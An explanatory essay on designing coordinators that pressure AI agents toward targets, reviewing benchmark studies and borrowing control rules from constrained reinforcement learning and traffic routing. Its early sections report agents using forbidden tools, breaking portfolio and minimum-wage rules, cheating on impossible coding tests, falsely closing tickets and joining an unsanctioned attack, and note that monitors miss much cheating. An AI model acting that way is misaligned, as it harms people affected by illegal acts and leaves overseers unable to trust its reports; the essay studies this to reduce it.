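Every model did worse under pressure, but the two columns do not isolate the effect of pressure, because an agent under pressure had up to thirteen stages in which to use the forbidden tool, compared with one. A model with a constant 4.7% chance at each stage would reach about 46% by the end, almost exactly GPT-4o's score. Gemini 2.0 Flash would have reached only 39% through repetition but reached 78%, so its chance per stage must have risen.

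The other ten models scored below what repetition at a constant rate would predict. Pressure may still have affected them, because some scenarios are more tempting than others, and the most tempting ones end early, which lowers the later total. To separate pressure from repetition, the experiment would have needed a group that received the same number of messages without the escalation.

Other results from the same experiment suggest that pressure did matter. With some models, including GPT-4o, more than 90% of the forbidden actions came right after a pressure message, and many agents cited the pressure as their reason. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models directly, the models said in over 99% of cases that they were not allowed to use the tool, so ignorance of the rules was not the cause.

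Giving the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name raised the average score under pressure from 46.9% to 64.2%, even though the warnings about its effects stayed the same. For o4-mini, the score rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. In terms of the switching rule, what holds an agent back depends partly on what an action is called. An owner who names a tool "bulk resolve" may see more false closures than one who names it "close without solving".

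### Rising targets compared with fixed ones

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) included the comparison group that PropensityBench lacked. Its benchmark, EconSafeBench, ran agents through 30 periods of business decisions with a memory of earlier periods. The performance target rose every ten periods in one group and stayed at its starting level in the matched group.

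In the portfolio scenario, an agent pursued a return target with a limit on the share of the fund it could hold in one risky asset. In the labour scenario, an agent set wages to meet a cost target, with a legal minimum of 2,320 yuan a month. By the last ten periods the cost target had fallen to 2,200 yuan, so the agent could meet it only by breaking the law. The table shows the percentage of decisions that broke the rule when the target rose.

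| Model | Portfolio, periods 11–20 | Portfolio, periods 21–30 | Wages, periods 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100 | 96.7 | 66.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 | 45 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 93.3 | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90 | 76.7 | 70 |
| Qwen3-Max | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| GLM-5 | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 66.7 |
| Average | 87.5 | 84.0 | 43.8 |

No model broke either rule in the first ten periods, and none broke the wage rule in the second ten. With fixed targets, no model broke either rule in any period. Both groups made the same number of decisions, so repetition cannot explain the difference.

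The results fit both predictions of the switching rule. Violations appeared only once the agents could no longer meet the target legally, and in the portfolio scenario seven of the eight models went from no violations to a violation rate of at least 90% in a single step. But the target also moved in steps, so a model whose violation rate rises gradually with pressure could have produced the same jump. Raising the target a little every period would show whether the models have a threshold.

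The percentages also leave out decisions in which the agent took no action. In a separate test of single decisions, where users asked outright for an illegal wage, GLM-5 took no action in 71% of cases, so its violation rate of 57% covers only the other 29%.

In a third scenario, however, where agents set prices on an online platform, seven of the eight models complied equally well whether the target rose or stayed fixed. Rising targets therefore don't always lead to violations, even among models that committed violations in other scenarios.

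The single-decision test also showed that an agent can break a rule when nobody asks it to. Given only a return target, GPT-5.4-mini broke the portfolio limit in 92% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 94%. When users explicitly asked for the same breach, none of the eight models committed it. In the wage test, however, the models rarely paid below the minimum unasked, but did so in 44% to 100% of decisions when a user asked. Checking a coordinator's orders for improper requests would therefore catch only some of the risk, because orders that look harmless can also lead to violations.

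### Impossibility and urgency

In EconSafeBench's comparison, raising the target also made it impossible to meet legally, so the impossibility alone could have caused the violations. If it did, softer wording would not help.

Jiang and Tang offer some evidence that urgency matters too. In the Tokyo example, the agent searched for trains and found that the fastest would arrive five hours late. After several more attempts, it decided that the urgency justified booking a flight as an exception. When the request had no urgent wording, the agent met the same obstacle but refused and explained that no permitted route was available. This is an illustrative case and does not show how often urgent wording changes what an agent does.

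They also tried shielding the part of the agent that makes plans from urgent messages and failing tools. If urgency and frustration drive the violations, shielding should reduce the drop in rule-following between low and high pressure. The drop shrank from 22 to 13 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 13 to 5 for Qwen3-32B, and from 17 to 15 for GPT-4o. Part of Qwen3-32B's apparent improvement is because it followed fewer rules under low pressure. Asking GPT-4o to review its own plans did not help, and its drop grew slightly to 18 points.

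A coordinator could apply the same idea by sending the target and deadline in neutral wording, without the history of missed targets. On these figures, that would reduce the harm from an impossible order but not eliminate it.

### Agents that hold firm or ask a human

In EconSafeBench's labour scenario, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-5 never paid less than the legal minimum, even when they could not meet the cost target otherwise. But GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 broke the portfolio limit in 90% to 100% of their later decisions. An agent that follows one rule under pressure may break another, so the owner has to test each rule that matters.

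The best contrary evidence is in *GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026). *GAIN* tested language models on 1,200 workplace scenarios in hiring, customer support, advertising and finance, in which a company rule conflicted with a business goal. The model could follow the rule, break it as an exception, or refer the decision to a superior. Most scenarios added one of five kinds of pressure, such as a threat from a client, an appeal to loyalty, or a private instruction from an executive.

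Without pressure, GPT-5 referred the decision to a superior in 31% of cases. Under pressure, it did so in 54% to 72% of cases, depending on the kind of pressure. When the pressure was a personal reward such as a bonus, GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss broke the rule in at most 4% of cases. Human workers recruited online broke the rule in 11% of cases without pressure and in 33% when a superior or colleague encouraged them to.

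By contrast, Gemma 3, Qwen-3 and Phi-4 broke the rule in 68% to 76% of cases with no pressure. These violations may not be faults, because Kawarada and colleagues designed the rules to be imperfect and treat a sensible exception as good judgement. The scenarios were invented and written in Japanese, and each involved only one decision, so no agent faced repeated failure.

The options given to agents may explain much of the contrast between GAIN and PropensityBench. GAIN offers referral to a superior as one of three acceptable answers. In PropensityBench an agent could give up, but doing so only brought a stronger message. Zhong and colleagues directly tested the effect of letting agents stop and ask for help. They told agents to submit a short phrase requesting human intervention if they found an error in the task, which ended the run. On tasks with contradictory tests, this cut GPT-5's cheating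 rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

The switching rule shows why the coordinator's response to such a report matters. Suppose a ticket agent can resolve 8 tickets and report the other 2 as more than it can handle, at a total cost of 2. If the coordinator gives full credit for the report, compliance is 1.0, and reporting beats false closure at every pressure. With credit of 0.9, the agent switches to false closures at a pressure of 30 instead of 20. With no credit, reporting only adds to the cost of honest work, so the agent never chooses it.

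An agent that gets full credit for reporting that an order cannot be met may start to report work that it could have done. In GAIN, GPT-4.1-mini referred 80% of decisions to a superior even without pressure. The owner can check a sample of reports and lower the target when the reports prove correct. On the original, solvable coding tasks, the option to ask for a human reduced performance only slightly.

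Clear instructions can also help, though how much depends on the task. On the small coding problems, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases under loose instructions and in 1% under strict ones that told it to stop and explain any faulty test. Under the strict instructions, o3 still cheated in 33% of cases. On the large software projects, the strict instructions reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

Taking away the means to cheat is more reliable. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to near zero, but it also made agents worse at solvable tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored their performance on those tasks and stopped cheating by editing the tests, but other ways of cheating still worked. For the ticket agents, the equivalent would be a system that closes a ticket only after the customer confirms that the problem is solved.

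### Newer models and the owner's own agents

The newest models in these experiments are GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, and none of the experiments covers the leading models of late 2026. In EconSafeBench's single decisions, those two had the lowest overall violation rates, at 10.7% and 8.5%, while the other six ranged from about 24% to 41%. But once the portfolio target rose too high to meet, they broke the limit as readily as most of the others, so a good score on single decisions did not predict how a model would respond to a rising target. Newer or more capable models also don't always cheat less. In ImpossibleBench, the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7, but GPT-5, the strongest model tested, still cheated on more than half of the large-project tasks.

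An incident in July 2026 involved later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by METR and Redwood Research, describes how about 700 OpenAI agents joined an unsanctioned attack during an evaluation, after agents with accidentally impossible tasks had started looking for ways to cheat. The pressure it describes came from agents recruiting one another, so the incident is evidence about impossible tasks but not about a coordinator that presses harder after each shortfall.

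All the controlled experiments tested agents one at a time, and none had a coordinator that adjusted its pressure to a whole group's measured result. They show that an impossible order can push an agent into an extreme action, but they don't give a level of pressure at which an owner can expect that to happen. To look for that level, the owner can give a single agent an order known to be impossible, in a setting where it can do no real harm, and repeat the trial at several levels of pressure. At each level, the owner should record how often the agent honestly falls short, reports the problem, or takes an extreme action.

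The compliance measure can't be used for this count because it records an extreme action as a success. Automated monitors also miss many cases. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, language models checking the agents' work caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on small coding problems but only 42% to 65% on large projects. For the ticket agents, a person would have to read a sample of closed tickets or ask customers whether their problems were solved.

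## Set how fast pressure rises and where it stops

An owner who knows the pressure at which agents switch to extreme actions still has to keep the coordinator below it. Constrained reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, deals with a similar problem and has an exact formula for how the pressure rises. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The constrained version adds a cost, such as the number of times a robot touches a hazard, and a limit on that cost. The program then learns to maximise

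reward − λ · cost

where λ is the penalty multiplier. After each round of training, the standard rule changes the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, λ + η · (cost − limit))

The multiplier rises in proportion to the violation, falls in proportion to any spare margin, and never drops below zero. The step size η sets how fast it changes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for breaking the limit. For a coordinator of many agents, the multiplier corresponds to pressure, and the violation corresponds to the shortfall.

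### Why the accumulating rule swings

The multiplier is a running sum of past violations, because each update adds to the last. It keeps rising until the cost falls back to its limit, so it peaks just when the program needs no further correction.

Suppose a robot's pursuit of reward raises its cost by 20 units a round, and each point of the multiplier lowers that cost by 1 unit a round. A multiplier of 20 therefore holds the cost steady. The cost starts 10 units above its limit, and the step size is 1.

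| Round | Multiplier | Cost above limit | Cost above limit with a proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 30 | 0 | −5 |
| 2 | 30 | −10 | −7.5 |
| 3 | 20 | −10 | −1.3 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 20 | 10 | −0.5 |

In round 1 the cost is back at its limit, but the multiplier is 10 points higher than it needs to be, so the cost keeps falling. By the time the multiplier is back at 20, the cost is 10 units too low. The cycle repeats every six rounds, like the ticket count with a gain of 1 and counts that arrive a day late. The lag here comes from the learner, which keeps changing while the multiplier is out of balance, and not from late measurements. A smaller step would slow these swings but wouldn't make them die away.

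Real learners usually have some damping. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, build on an analysis by Platt and Barr from the 1980s, which combines the two update rules into the equation of a damped spring:

x″ + A · x′ + η · g(x) · ∇g(x) = 0

Here x stands for the program's adjustable settings, g for the violation, and ∇g for the direction in which the violation grows fastest. The last term pulls the program back towards the limit as a spring would. The friction comes from A, which depends on how sharply the reward and the cost bend as the settings change. In the table both are straight lines, so there is no friction.

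### What the three terms do

Stooke and colleagues replaced the running sum with a rule that control engineers call PID, for proportional, integral and derivative:

λ = max(0, K_P · violation + K_I · accumulated violation + K_D · latest rise in cost)

The proportional term responds to the present violation and disappears with it. It adds friction to the spring equation, so the swings shrink in the table's last column, where K_P is 0.5. The accumulating term supplies the steady pressure that the program still needs once the violation is zero. The rate-of-change term adds pressure whenever the cost is rising, even before it exceeds the limit. It ignores falling costs, so it does not slow their fall.

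The tests used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. The main comparisons covered four tasks, with robots ranging from a simple moving point to a four-legged one with twelve joints. Stooke and colleagues added up how far the cost exceeded its limit throughout training. In all four tasks, a proportional term reduced this total when the accumulation rate was below 0.1. They plotted the reductions but gave no overall percentage. In one of the harder tasks, the rate-of-change term also removed the initial overshoot.

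Fast accumulation alone could also stop the swings, but the multiplier then jumped between its extremes and the robot earned less reward. An owner who judged the coordinator only by the shortfall would miss either problem.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the cost exceeded its limit during training, for four learning algorithms on two tasks. PID kept the cost within its limit more often than the plain rule in seven of the eight comparisons, by 2 to 15 percentage points. The paper's own method, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), did better than PID in all eight, by 2 to 30 points. Even in ADRC's best result, the cost was over the limit 29% of the time, and results varied widely between runs.

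ADRC estimates how much the cost is drifting for reasons other than the multiplier and compensates for that drift. It also starts the limit at the current cost and tightens it gradually. In one test, the violation rate rose from 33% to 65% without this gradual tightening. A ticket coordinator could likewise start from the current count and raise the target in small steps.

Other tests found less benefit from PID. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference from the plain rule after considerable tuning. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues found neither consistently better across eight tasks with two cost limits each. In one navigation task with a limit of 10, the plain rule's cost averaged 9.1 and PID's 27.5. In a task with a simulated ant and a limit of 25, the plain rule averaged 27.8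 and PID 18.6. They tried only one PID setting, with no rate-of-change term, so better tuning might have changed the result, though an owner would face the same tuning problem.

When measurements are noisy, the accumulating rule stores their errors along with the real violations. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making*, point out that counting only violations and ignoring any spare margin doesn't solve this, because the multiplier could then never fall. Their method applies the stored pressure plus a multiple of the latest violation, and each round it moves the stored pressure only part of the way towards the applied pressure. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also adds an instant response to a slower multiplier. Smoothing the measurements is simpler,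 but it adds delay.

None of these refinements has become a clear successor to PID. They mostly deal with limits that the learner can meet, so a different method is needed for orders that are impossible to carry out.

### How pressure builds up on an impossible order

Suppose the ticket target is 1,000 again and the agents can honestly resolve 800. With a shortfall of 200 and a step of 0.01, the coordinator adds 2 points of pressure each round. Starting from zero, pressure reaches the agents' switching point of 20 after ten rounds and passes it on the next. If false closures count, the shortfall then disappears. If the owner has blocked false closures, the count stays at 800 and pressure reaches 100 after fifty rounds.

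The owner then lowers the target to 780, which the agents exceed by 20. Pressure now falls by only 0.2 a round, so it takes 500 rounds to return to zero, ten times as long as it took to build up. *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2020) describes the usual engineering case of this problem, called windup, in which a controller's signal reaches its maximum while the controller keeps accumulating error. In the ticket example, the agents have reached their maximum instead, with the same result.

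The stored pressure does no harm while honest work meets the target, but it becomes dangerous at the next disturbance. Suppose that a hundred rounds after the owner lowers the target, a software fault cuts the agents' honest capacity to 600. Each agent can then resolve 6 of the 7.8 tickets it owes, which puts its switching point at about 17. Because pressure is still at 80, the whole group would immediately take any extreme action still open to it.

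With a ceiling of 15, the pressure would have stopped rising in the eighth round, below both switching points. It would then have taken 75 rounds to subside.

The accumulating rule also raises pressure fastest where it is most dangerous. A target of 1,600 leaves a shortfall of 800, which adds 8 points a round. That target also lowers the switching point to 8, so the coordinator reaches it in one round. Limiting how much the pressure can rise per round would give the owner more time to notice, but the pressure would still reach the switching point eventually.

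### Five ways to limit the pressure

The table compares the plain rule with four alternatives, each set so that a shortfall of 200 produces a pressure of at most 15. The last column describes a different group of agents with a feasible target of 700 tickets. They close 650 without pressure and 5 more for each point of pressure, so they need a pressure of 10 to reach the target.

| Rule | Pressure after 50 rounds of the impossible order | Rounds to unwind at target 780 | Lasting shortfall on the feasible order |
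|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accumulation | 100 | 500 | 0 |
| Ceiling on the message only | 15 | 500 | 0 |
| Ceiling on the stored total | 15 | 75 | 0 |
| Leakage of 13% a round | 15 | 17 | 36 |
| Proportional pressure only | 15 | 0 | 36 |

Proportional pressure sets the pressure at 0.075 points per missing ticket and stores nothing, so it cannot wind up. But it leaves a permanent shortfall, because the pressure fades as the agents approach the target, and they settle where the remaining gap produces just enough pressure to hold them there. Halving that gap would take 0.35 points per missing ticket, which would raise the pressure on the impossible order to 70.

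A ceiling keeps the advantages of accumulation only if it also stops the stored total from growing. If the coordinator limits only the wording of its messages while the total climbs to 100, the messages stay at full strength for 425 rounds after the owner eases the target. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) uses a ceiling of 50 and freezes the stored total whenever the multiplier is at the ceiling and the violation would push it higher. The paper offers no proof that this makes training safe.

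The same fault can occur at the lower end. If the stored total could go below zero, 500 rounds of beating the target by 20 would leave it at −100, and a new shortfall of 200 would then produce no pressure for 50 rounds. The standard rule prevents this by stopping the total at zero. *SPPID* (2026) instead feeds the limited output back into the stored total, which then drains back to zero.

Leakage removes a fixed share of the stored pressure every round. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaced the plain sum with a weighted average because the sum rose too quickly when the limit was tight and the program started out unsafe. But leakage leaves the same permanent shortfall as proportional pressure, because the two rules produce the same pressure when the shortfall is steady.

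An owner who chooses leakage should know that it also changes the coordinator's effective target, while the stated target stays the same. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) describes a method in which the learner may relax a limit, with a penalty that grows with the square of the relaxation. The best relaxation is proportional to the multiplier, and substituting it into the update produces a leak. In the ticket example, each point of pressure lowers the effective target by about 13 tickets. At a pressure of 15, the target is 200 tickets lower, which is exactly the shortfall.

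The coordinator can instead lower the target openly when rising pressure brings no progress. It might do so when the count has not risen by more than its normal variation over several rounds, provided it has waited longer than the loop's delay. Lowering the target deals with the cause, but the coordinator could mistake a slow response for no response, and agents that learn the rule could stall to get an easier target. The coordinator also has to reset the stored pressure when it lowers the target. Otherwise, if it lowered the target to exactly 800, the shortfall would be zero and the pressure would stay where it was indefinitely.

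When orders conflict, the owner also has to decide which one gives way. In *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026) trained a simulated car to imitate a driver under two limits. The car had to brake hard enough to avoid pedestrians and keep its total acceleration low, but it could not do both when a pedestrian appeared at short range.

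| Training method | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| The driver it imitated | 18% |
| Acceleration limit only | 31% |
| Both limits with equal priority | 14% |
| Pedestrian limit first | 0% |

When the two limits had equal priority, the car broke both to some extent. When the pedestrian limit ranked first, the car met it and broke the acceleration limit as little as possible. Andrews and colleagues prove that their method reaches this outcome for a class of well-behaved problems that excludes most neural networks, though it also worked for the toy car's network. The equivalent for the ticket agents would be to rank "do not close unresolved tickets" above the daily target, so that they miss the target when they can't meet both.

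### Whether a ceiling lets agents ignore feasible orders

Some feasible orders need more pressure than a ceiling allows. If the second group of agents needed a pressure of 18 to reach 700 tickets, a ceiling of 15 would leave them permanently 15 tickets short. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) shows that capping the multipliers is mathematically the same as relaxing some of the limits, so the method itself allows such shortfalls. High pressure would also be safe in this case, because the agents can reach the target honestly.

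The coordinator cannot tell this case from an impossible order by the count alone. At the ceiling, it can stop pressing and ask for a check, and the owner can find out what the agents are capable of. If the order proves feasible, the owner can raise the ceiling for that order alone. A shortfall of 15 tickets in the meantime is a small loss compared with 200 false closures a day. The argument is weaker where a shortfall is itself dangerous, as in a power grid short of supply. There the owner needs another way to act, such as direct control of some equipment, instead of a higher ceiling on requests.

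*CSPO* (2026) combines a capped multiplier with an extra penalty that applies only during a violation. This pushes harder on feasible orders and leaves no built-up pressure to remove afterward. If an order is impossible, the violation never ends, so the extra penalty stays in place. A coordinator using this method would need a ceiling on the sum of the multiplier and the penalty.

A ceiling also protects only against the orders the owner had in mind when setting it. In the ticket example, a ceiling of 15 is below the switching point for targets up to about 1,090. Above that, the agents switch before the pressure reaches the ceiling, so the owner has to limit the target as well. The owner also can't copy a ceiling from another system. Spoor and colleagues used a ceiling of 100 in their PID runs and Hou and colleagues used 50, but Stooke and colleagues showed that if all rewards are multiplied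 by ten, the multiplier has to be ten times higher to have the same effect. The effect of the pressure depends on how strong it is relative to the agents' other motives.

For most coordinators, the best starting point is an accumulating rule with a ceiling on the stored total and a small proportional term. If the pressure reaches the ceiling and the count does not improve, the coordinator should ask for a check. After the check, the owner should either lower the target and reset the pressure, or raise the ceiling.

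### Many agents under one limit

When several agents share a limit, the coordinator has to decide whose behaviour should change. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) bases the multiplier on the group's total cost but divides that cost among the agents when they learn, so each one adjusts according to its own estimated contribution. A ticket coordinator could likewise use the group's total to set the pressure and individual records to decide which agents receive it. Those records would need to include more than counts of closed tickets, which favour agents that cheat.

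*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each agent its own capped multiplier, then uses the average of these multipliers when the agents choose actions. An average can hide a local problem. If 10 of 100 agents have a multiplier of 15 and the rest have zero, the average is only 1.5.

Some designs have no central coordinator. *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has agents exchange multipliers only with their neighbours, because sharing them more widely could expose private information. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) has agents agree on a multiplier through repeated exchanges. With a fixed step size, the agreed value stays close to the ideal one but does not fully converge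 to it.

Even perfectly chosen pressure may not get all the work covered. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers agents that must keep visiting two areas. At the ideal multipliers, both areas are equally rewarding, so an agent can get the same reward by staying in one and neglecting the other. If the ticket agents had to cover a billing queue and a technical queue, equal pressure on both would give them no reason to divide the work, and obedient copies of one model might all choose the same queue. The coordinator would have to assign the agents explicitly.

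Pressure can also rise too slowly. In *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*, Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026) simulated a wireless network in which base stations had energy budgets and users had limits on how often they could switch stations. One method adjusted the penalties between training runs. The other raised them at every time step as the agents used up their budgets, and it came close to its final performance after a single training run. With tight budgets, however, its penalties built up slowly and restrained the agents late. Rescaling the penalties removed much of this disadvantage.

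After training, Jeong and colleagues' system enforced the budgets by blocking any action that would exceed one. The penalties only influenced how the agents spread their use over time. The same division suits a coordinator of AI agents. The system should block actions that must never happen, such as deleting a customer's records to clear a ticket, and use pressure only to influence the rest.

### Where a penalty and an urgent message differ

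The calculations above treat pressure as a number with a predictable effect. A multiplier comes close to that, because doubling it doubles the weight of the cost in the formula the program learns from. But a coordinator that stores its pressure as a number from 0 to 100 still has to turn that number into a message. No wording is exactly twice as urgent as another, and a small change of wording could have a large effect or none. More pressure may also change the kind of response, as when GPT-5 referred more decisions to a superior in Kawarada and colleagues' workplace scenarios.

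Another difference is that a multiplier changes what a program learns over many rounds of training, whereas an urgent message usually goes to a model that has finished training. The slow swings of the spring equation may therefore not appear, and the loop's delay may come mostly from measurement. The accumulation still applies because it happens in the coordinator.

Pressure may be harder to lower when it is sent as messages. When a multiplier falls from 100 to 10, the new value replaces the old one, but a language model that keeps its conversation history can still have last week's "no exceptions" in its input above today's milder request. Restarting the conversation or removing old orders from it would be the closest equivalent to resetting the stored total.

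The pressure also has a different purpose. In constrained reinforcement learning, the penalty usually discourages harm while the reward encourages the task, so too much pressure makes a robot overcautious. A ticket coordinator applies pressure to complete the task, and too much leads to false closures. The arithmetic of ceilings and windup is the same, but a violation rate measured on simulated robots is weak evidence of how often language models would cheat under the same rule. The owner can reuse the rule's structure but has to set the step size and ceiling by testing the actual agents with the actual messages.

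## Slow and spread the agents' responses

A ceiling limits what the coordinator sends, but the owner can also make the agents respond less strongly or at different times, or keep the signal from some of them. Road traffic is useful for studying these options because navigation apps send much the same information to many drivers, who act on it within minutes. Nobody presses the drivers harder when traffic is slow, so traffic provides evidence about shared signals and late responses but not about rising urgency.

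### Two roads and an outdated report

Krall, Burg and colleagues (2021), in *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion*, model two identical roads between the same two places. N is the number of cars on a road relative to its size, and one unit of time is the length of the trip when the road is empty. With N cars on the road, the trip takes (e^N − 1)/N. Dividing the cars by the travel time gives the rate at which they leave, so

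dN/dt = inflow − N² / (e^N − 1)

The outflow rises to about 0.65 when N is 1.6, then falls as the cars slow each other down. The two roads together can therefore carry about 1.3.

An app tells drivers the travel times t₁ and t₂, and the share who take road 1 is

e^(−β·t₁) / (e^(−β·t₁) + e^(−β·t₂))

Here β measures how closely drivers follow the app. When β is zero, drivers choose at random, and when it is very high, they all take the faster road. Krall and colleagues set it to 1, so 73% of drivers choose a road that is one unit faster.

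Suppose the total inflow is 1.1, about 85% of what the roads can carry. With fresh information, both roads settle at an N of 0.88. With outdated information, a small imbalance can grow. If road 1 is slightly fuller, most new drivers take road 2 once the delayed report shows this. New drivers keep taking road 2 after road 1 has emptied, because the report still shows the old queue. Road 2 then becomes fuller, and drivers switch back to road 1.

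Each swing is smaller than the last if the delay is short, and larger if the delay exceeds a critical value. Once N on either road exceeds 2.55, cars enter that road faster than they leave and it jams. The app then sends nearly everyone to the other road, which jams too.

The equations also show where the critical delay comes from. Let δ be the difference between the numbers of cars on the two roads. While it is small,

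dδ/dt = −a · δ(t) − b · δ(t − τ)

The last term is Budd's shower equation, with τ as the delay and b as the strength of the drivers' response. The term with a is new. It exists because a fuller road lets out more cars per minute, which shrinks the imbalance without anyone reading a report. Solving for the delay at which swings neither grow nor shrink gives

τ = arccos(−a/b) / √(b² − a²)

At an inflow of 1.1, a is 0.31 and b is 0.51, so the critical delay is about 5.5 times the length of an empty trip. Without the self-correcting term, it would be 3.1 times. When the inflow is below about three-quarters of capacity, a is larger than b and no delay can make the swings grow, so a reporting delay that causes a jam on a busy day can be harmless on a quiet one.

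The swings are also shorter than the general delay limit implies. Krall and colleagues estimate that a swing at the critical point lasts about twice the delay plus a constant, while in Budd's equation it lasts four times the delay. An owner who works out the delay from the length of a swing using Budd's ratio could therefore underestimate it in a system that partly corrects itself.

A ticket coordinator creates the same situation if it tells 100 agents which of two queues is longer and they all move there. Total capacity is ample, but the agents keep arriving where they are no longer needed.

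### Average the signal or tell fewer agents

Krall and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was to report travel times based on average traffic over a period instead of traffic at a single moment. When the information was one time unit old, averaging over any period reduced the traffic that the roads could carry before jamming. When it was 5 units old, only averaging over long periods helped, and when it was 10 units old, averaging over almost any period did.

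Averaging the coordinator's data adds delay, but it also shrinks swings. An average over the last 50 time units lags the latest figure by 25 units. A swing that lasts 15 units mostly cancels out over those 50, leaving less than a tenth of its original size in the report. If the information is nearly fresh, there is no swing to remove and the extra delay only does harm, so the owner should measure the delay before smoothing the data.

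The second remedy was to inform only some of the drivers and let the rest choose at random. In the equation for δ, this multiplies b by the informed share. At an inflow of 1.1, the roads are stable at any delay if at most 60% of drivers follow the app.

On two identical roads, however, the app has no value to begin with, because random choice already splits the traffic evenly. The more realistic test was a simulated grid of streets, five by five, where the central streets fill up first and drivers benefit from knowing it. There the result depended on the delay:

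- With a delay of 1, every reduction in the share of informed drivers made congestion start at a lower level of traffic.
- With delays of 5 and 15, the grid carried the most traffic when an intermediate share was informed.
- With a delay of 15, informing nobody could work better than informing everybody.

These are all simulations, and Krall and colleagues leave the size of the effect on real street networks to later work. For software agents, assigning named agents to each queue is better than random choice. Withholding the signal is mainly useful when the coordinator can't choose who responds, as with drivers.

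### Limit how strongly agents react

Traffic can swing even when the information has no delay. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, model drivers who gradually shift towards the faster road. On two full highways, each lets out a fixed number of cars however many are waiting. If z is the number of extra cars on road 2, r is the share of drivers who choose road 1 and λ is the total inflow, then

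dz/dt = λ · (1 − 2r)
dr/dt = r · (1 − r) · z

The share choosing road 1 rises as long as road 2 has the longer queue, so it peaks just when the queues are equal and no further shift is needed, much as the penalty multiplier did in constrained reinforcement learning. Bianchin and Pasqualetti prove that these swings repeat forever at the same size. When the same roads are not full, more cars leave the fuller one and the swings die away.

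Slowing all drivers' reactions by the same factor would only make the swings on the full roads longer. Bianchin and Pasqualetti instead let the reaction speed depend on congestion. In their example, drivers change routes only while at least one road is slower than normal, and they change faster as the slowdown worsens. In a simulated network of seven roads, this stopped swings that had persisted under a constant reaction speed.

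To use this remedy, an app would have to know each road's normal travel time in advance. The proof also assumes that a road lets out more cars as its travel time rises. This is false for a full road, so the proof doesn't cover the two-highway example that shows the problem most clearly. The evidence from real roads is also slight. The model was consistent with sensor data from two Californian freeways on one Friday in March 2020, but that cannot show that navigation apps caused the swings.

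Garjani, Cherukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks*, change the information instead of the drivers. They consider any number of parallel roads and ask how steeply the reported travel time may rise as a road fills up. If the steepest rise is ℓ, traffic near the balance point is certain to settle when

ℓ < 2μ / (λ · η)

Here μ is how readily the slowest-draining road lets out more cars as it fills, λ is the total inflow, and η is how strongly drivers respond to the report. The condition works like a limit on gain, so if there are twice as many drivers, or they respond twice as strongly, the report must change half as much. This is another reason for a coordinator to weaken its signal as the number of agents grows.

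Their numerical example has five roads and very responsive drivers, with η at 20. The limit on ℓ is then 0.2, while the real travel time on the fifth road rises by up to 30 for each unit of density. The designed report is therefore almost flat, with every road shown as taking between about 6 and 7 time units, however full it is. At the balance point, drivers see a time of 6 for the fifth road, which actually takes only 3.8.

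This keeps the fifth road from overfilling, which happens with true travel times once η reaches 7.94. But it works by misinforming drivers, who may stop trusting the app when they notice. Garjani and colleagues therefore penalize inaccurate reports, and they find that a small penalty makes reports much more accurate while barely increasing total travel time. Even with such a penalty, the report in the example is far from the truth on the road that most drivers use. An owner can avoid the problem by sending accurate figures and limiting how many agents may move at once.

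The model also has no reporting delay. Drivers adjust gradually, but always to the current state of the roads, so an owner with late data can't rely on this condition alone.

### One car that does not chase the gap

Swings can also arise when every agent follows the same sensible instruction. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) put 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre circular track. They told the drivers to follow the car in front safely and to emphasise catching up if a gap opened. There were no junctions or lane changes, but within three minutes each run produced a wave of braking that travelled backwards round the circle.

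One car could switch to a different rule. In the first run, it held a steady speed whenever that was safe, let a gap open when the car in front sped up, and used that gap to avoid braking when the car in front slowed down. The researchers changed the car's target speed during the run.

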